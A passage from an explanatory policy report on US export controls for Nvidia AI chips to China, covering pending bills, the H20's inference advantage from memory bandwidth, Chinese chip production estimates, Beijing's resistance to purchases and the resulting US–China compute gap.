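One of the commentaries that CNAS collected in August 2025 argued that America should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. The provider of a rented chip can cut off the customer, which Nvidia cannot easily do after a sale. The new rule may still permit such rentals, because BIS can grant licences, but it lets the government decide which arrangements to allow. A bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would put BIS's authority over some forms of remote access into statute. The Institute for Security and Technology expected the bill to require cloud companies to do more to verify their customers' identities.

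The Chip Security Act is meant to curb smuggling by requiring controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, so that BIS could learn when one was somewhere it wasn't allowed. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, said the bill would not require costly hardware changes or a "kill switch" to disable misused chips. A former BIS enforcement official expected companies to report many false alarms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

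More reports would be of limited use without people to act on them. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) called BIS "chronically understaffed and underfunded" and proposed placing intelligence experts alongside its staff. The article also argued that allowing H20 sales made enforcement more necessary, because someone has to check that the chips go only to approved buyers and stay with them. A ban on all sales would not require that check, and the 15 percent payment did not obviously fund it.

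The AI OVERWATCH Act addresses bargaining with the president most directly. It would let Congress review advanced chip exports much as it reviews major arms sales, where the president must notify lawmakers and they can try to block the sale. An explainer in Lawfare described the bill as part of a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 21 January 2026 with support from both parties, and the bill would also ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). If it became law, a company could no longer rely on an agreement with the president alone. The fixed ban on Blackwell sales would be a stronger check than the review, which might be weak in practice because a president can veto a resolution that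 blocks a sale.

Nvidia has defeated one such proposal before. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. Supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but lawmakers left it out in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described this as a major lobbying success for the company. A year later Congress was again considering stricter chip controls in the defence bill. According to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), members were waiting for the president's approval to go ahead.

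## What the chip sales mean for AI competition with China

In 2023 Kilcrease told Palmer that the chip controls had removed China's choice between national resilience and commercial motives. Washington's decisions on the H20 and H200 partly restored that choice, and the Chinese government has so far mostly chosen resilience. Its resistance to the sales has probably limited their effect on AI competition more than any condition Washington attached to the licences.

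Kilcrease has long seen advanced chips as a way for the United States to slow China's progress, and on the January 2026 CSIS podcast she discussed whether the United States was still on track to win the technology race. She does not appear to have publicly estimated how much the H20 would help Chinese developers, though others have, including her CNAS colleagues Janet Egan and James Sanders.

### Why a chip weak at training can be strong at inference

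AI developers use compute, the processing power of chips in data centres, mainly for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers.

During training, a chip processes thousands of words at once. It does a lot of arithmetic for every number it fetches from memory, so its processing power usually limits its speed. When a model answers a user, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. If the chip is serving only one user, it spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory.

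US limits covered processing power but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia designed the H20 with less processing power and more memory bandwidth. In ChinaTalk's August 2025 podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND said the H20 carries six units of high-bandwidth memory, while the H100 has five. US rules barred the H100 from China at that time, but BIS's January 2026 rule lets exporters seek licences for it. The table gives Nvidia's published figures, and Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* lists the same memory and bandwidth for the H20.

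| | H20 | H100 | H200 | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 | Speed of training and of reading a prompt |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 | Size of the model and number of conversations a chip can hold |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 | Speed of writing an answer |

Suppose a model has 70 billion one-byte parameters, or 70 gigabytes. An H20 takes about 17.5 milliseconds to read the parameters for each token it generates for one user, and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 takes about 20.9 milliseconds just to read the parameters. The H20 therefore generates about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48, although the H100 has nearly seven times the processing power.

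The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in April 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference. That is almost exactly the difference in bandwidth, so the estimate should hold when memory is the bottleneck, as it is here, but not for all inference. When a chip serves many users together, it reads the parameters once but does the arithmetic for each of them, and in this simplified example the H100 overtakes the H20 at somewhat more than 40 users. The H100 is also faster at reading a long prompt, because it can process many of the prompt's tokens together.

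Developers now use inference in building models, both to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Heim argued that these changes had made the H20 more useful. The chip also has some use in ordinary training. IFP cites reports from Tencent, a Chinese technology company, suggesting that it used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model.

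Trump's description of the H20 as "obsolete" is therefore fair only for its processing power. BIS seems to have accepted that memory matters too, since its January 2026 rule set thresholds for both.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Both camps want the United States to lead in AI, as the historian Chris Miller observed on ChinaTalk, but they disagree about how it should do so.

Supporters say that sales keep Chinese developers on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, and deny Huawei the customers it needs to improve its own chips. Lutnick has spoken of getting China addicted to American technology. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang said in May 2025 that the controls assumed China could not make AI chips, and that he called this assumption "clearly wrong". An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued that denying China American chips would push it to develop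 its own more effectively. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, similarly argued against sweeping new limits after the Nvidia affair and preferred targeted enforcement.

Critics reply that China is building its own chips anyway, and that the sales ease its shortage in the meantime. In CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025), Egan compares chips to generators, since the manufacturer does not control what a customer powers with one and the customer can later replace it. She accepts that CUDA ties developers to Nvidia to some extent, but points out that American companies have become less dependent on Nvidia. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia chips for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own. Anthropic has shifted most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google.

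These examples show that a determined developer can leave CUDA, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly Chinese developers could do so. Google had spent about a decade on its chips and could have them made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. US rules bar Huawei from having its chips made there. Heim also said that Huawei's chips overheat and that their software still needs work. China therefore does depend on Nvidia in the short term, but probably at least as much because good alternatives are scarce as because of CUDA.

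That scarcity weakens the other half of the supporters' argument, that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei, because Nvidia can do so only if Huawei has chips left to sell.

### How many chips China can make

US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei would make about 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was forecast at the time to sell about a million H20s in China, five times as many. Heim considered the quantity of chips more important than their quality, and said that if he could ask for one thing, it would be fewer H20s.

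Memory was a large part of Huawei's difficulty. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 4.0 for the H20. The United States had also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. IFP thought Huawei had stockpiled enough parts for about a million 910Cs.

Egan and Sanders estimated in their CNAS analysis that China would produce chips in 2026 with the combined processing power of 390,000 H200s. They averaged two forecasts. The research firm SemiAnalysis's was 300,000 910Cs, and Bloomberg's was 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of a newer model. Production could be much higher if China solves its memory problem. In December 2025, Chris McGuire used more generous assumptions in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). He calculated that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four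 million in 2027, its output would equal only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

On these numbers, an imported Nvidia chip in 2025 or 2026 mostly added to China's compute and took few sales from Huawei. The supporters' argument is stronger over a longer period, because a company that expects to lose customers has less reason to build factories. But the Chinese government can pay for factories and steer customers to Huawei. Heim said the big Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei chips as a hedge because they could not tell when the US government would next cut them off. The policy reversals of 2025 may therefore have helped Huawei, whichever policy was right.

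Huang's figures for Nvidia's market share in China do not show how much of the lost chip supply Huawei has replaced. In October 2025 he said that the share had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Ma 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, had already objected to an earlier version of the claim, in which the share had fallen to 50 percent. He said the controls had shrunk the whole market, so Huawei could gain share without coming close to replacing the missing chips.

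### How the Chinese government responded

S&P Global (2025) reported in November that the Chinese government had objected to the use of H20s on security grounds. On Nvidia's earnings call that month, Colette Kress said the company was disappointed that it could not ship "more competitive data center compute products to China".

The H200 was harder to refuse because it is a much better chip. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate in authoritative Chinese media over whether to buy H200s for faster progress or reject them to build up domestic supply. The government did not publish a formal ban, but officials blocked the chips at customs, told companies not to buy them "unless necessary", and reportedly discussed exemptions for universities and for research and development. Egan and Sanders thought this vagueness helped China by preserving its leverage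 before a summit with Trump and keeping demand uncertain enough for Huawei to grow. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

This response partly supports each side. Chinese officials who discourage purchases of Nvidia chips presumably believe, as Lutnick does, that the purchases would hold back domestic producers. But a strategy of keeping China dependent on American technology works only if China is willing to buy it, and Rhodium Group had pointed out after the H20 reversal that the strategy conflicts with China's effort to end that dependence.

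### The gap in late 2026

Chinese models remained somewhat behind American ones. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the House committee on China in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed by "several months or more". In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the best models on each side is probably larger than comparisons of public models suggest.

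The gap in chips was wider. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, and that the gap in computing power would be even larger because American chips are better. A lab with fewer chips can still train a strong model, partly by learning from methods others have published. The shortage probably does more to limit how many experiments it can run and how many users it can serve. H20s would particularly help Chinese labs serve users, including those in other countries.

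Many of the chips that Chinese companies use are outside China. ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts this practice. Unnamed sources told the Business Times that Moonshot, which develops Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

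Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that if Washington curbed remote access and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American compute in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. This implies that these channels would otherwise supply about half of Chinese firms' compute.

The American advantage in 2030 depends heavily on how well China's own factories do. If they do poorly, the advantage would be 17-fold under strict enforcement and 5-fold under a more permissive policy of selling Chinese companies access to American data centres. If they do well, it would be 5-fold and 3-fold respectively. Strict controls therefore gain the United States much more if Chinese chipmaking does poorly, and nobody can yet know whether it will. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*,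 also argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without investment at home.

The value of a delay depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group traces much of the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If that process gives whoever is ahead a decisive lead, a few months or a modest supply of chips could matter enormously. If its effects arrive gradually, Washington has less reason to give up sales for a short delay.

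### What the H20 decision changed

The August 2025 decision itself added very little to China's compute. In April 2025, IFP described $16 billion of H20 orders covering about 1.3 million chips, or roughly $12,000 each. At that price, the $50 million of sales that Nvidia reported in November 2025 amounted to about 4,000 chips. Chinese companies had already bought about a million H20s before the April restriction. AMD's MI308 sales were larger, but still small compared with Nvidia's earlier orders.

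The next table compares the main sources by processing power, measured in H100 equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100. The figure for licensed sales in 2026 assumes a price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip.

| Source | Approximate processing power, in H100s |
|---|---|
| H20s bought before April 2025 | 150,000 |
| H20 sales reported in November 2025 | 600 |
| Licensed H200-generation sales reported in November 2026 | 80,000 to 96,000 |
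| Chips that TSMC made for Chinese firms | 1 million |
| Expected Chinese production in 2026 | 390,000 |

The TSMC figure comes from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), in which Heim described production that partly broke US rules. It overlaps with the last row because Huawei builds some of its chips from these TSMC parts. The table excludes rented chips because they never enter China.

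Smuggling is the hardest source to measure. RAND reported in May 2025 that even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist judged in a report published by CNAS that smuggling was probably extensive enough to undermine the controls significantly. In December 2026, McGuire still treated the number as an open question in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

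The H20 could have contributed more than its processing power suggests. The 1.3 million chips on order in April 2025 had the processing power of about 190,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 1.5 million. If Chinese customers had received them all, China could have run far more AI services and generated far more training data. The April restriction stopped those orders, and after August the Chinese government's objections kept most of them from resuming.

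Critics of the reversal sometimes claim more than this record supports. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025), a letter in The Wall Street Journal, argued that the H20 controls had been working. It cited the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who had named chip controls as the company's biggest constraint. But IFP quoted a similar remark from him before the H20 restriction began. His remarks are good evidence that Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, but little evidence of how four months without new H20s affected them.

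The H200 decision could matter much more. BIS's January 2026 rule limits China's purchases of each chip to half of what American customers have bought. Egan and Sanders estimated that this limit would allow up to 850,000 H200s, about twice China's expected production for the year. They doubted that Nvidia could supply that many without delaying American orders, because the H200 needs the same TSMC production lines as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. Nvidia's licensed sales had probably used about a tenth of the allowance by the time it halted shipments in November.
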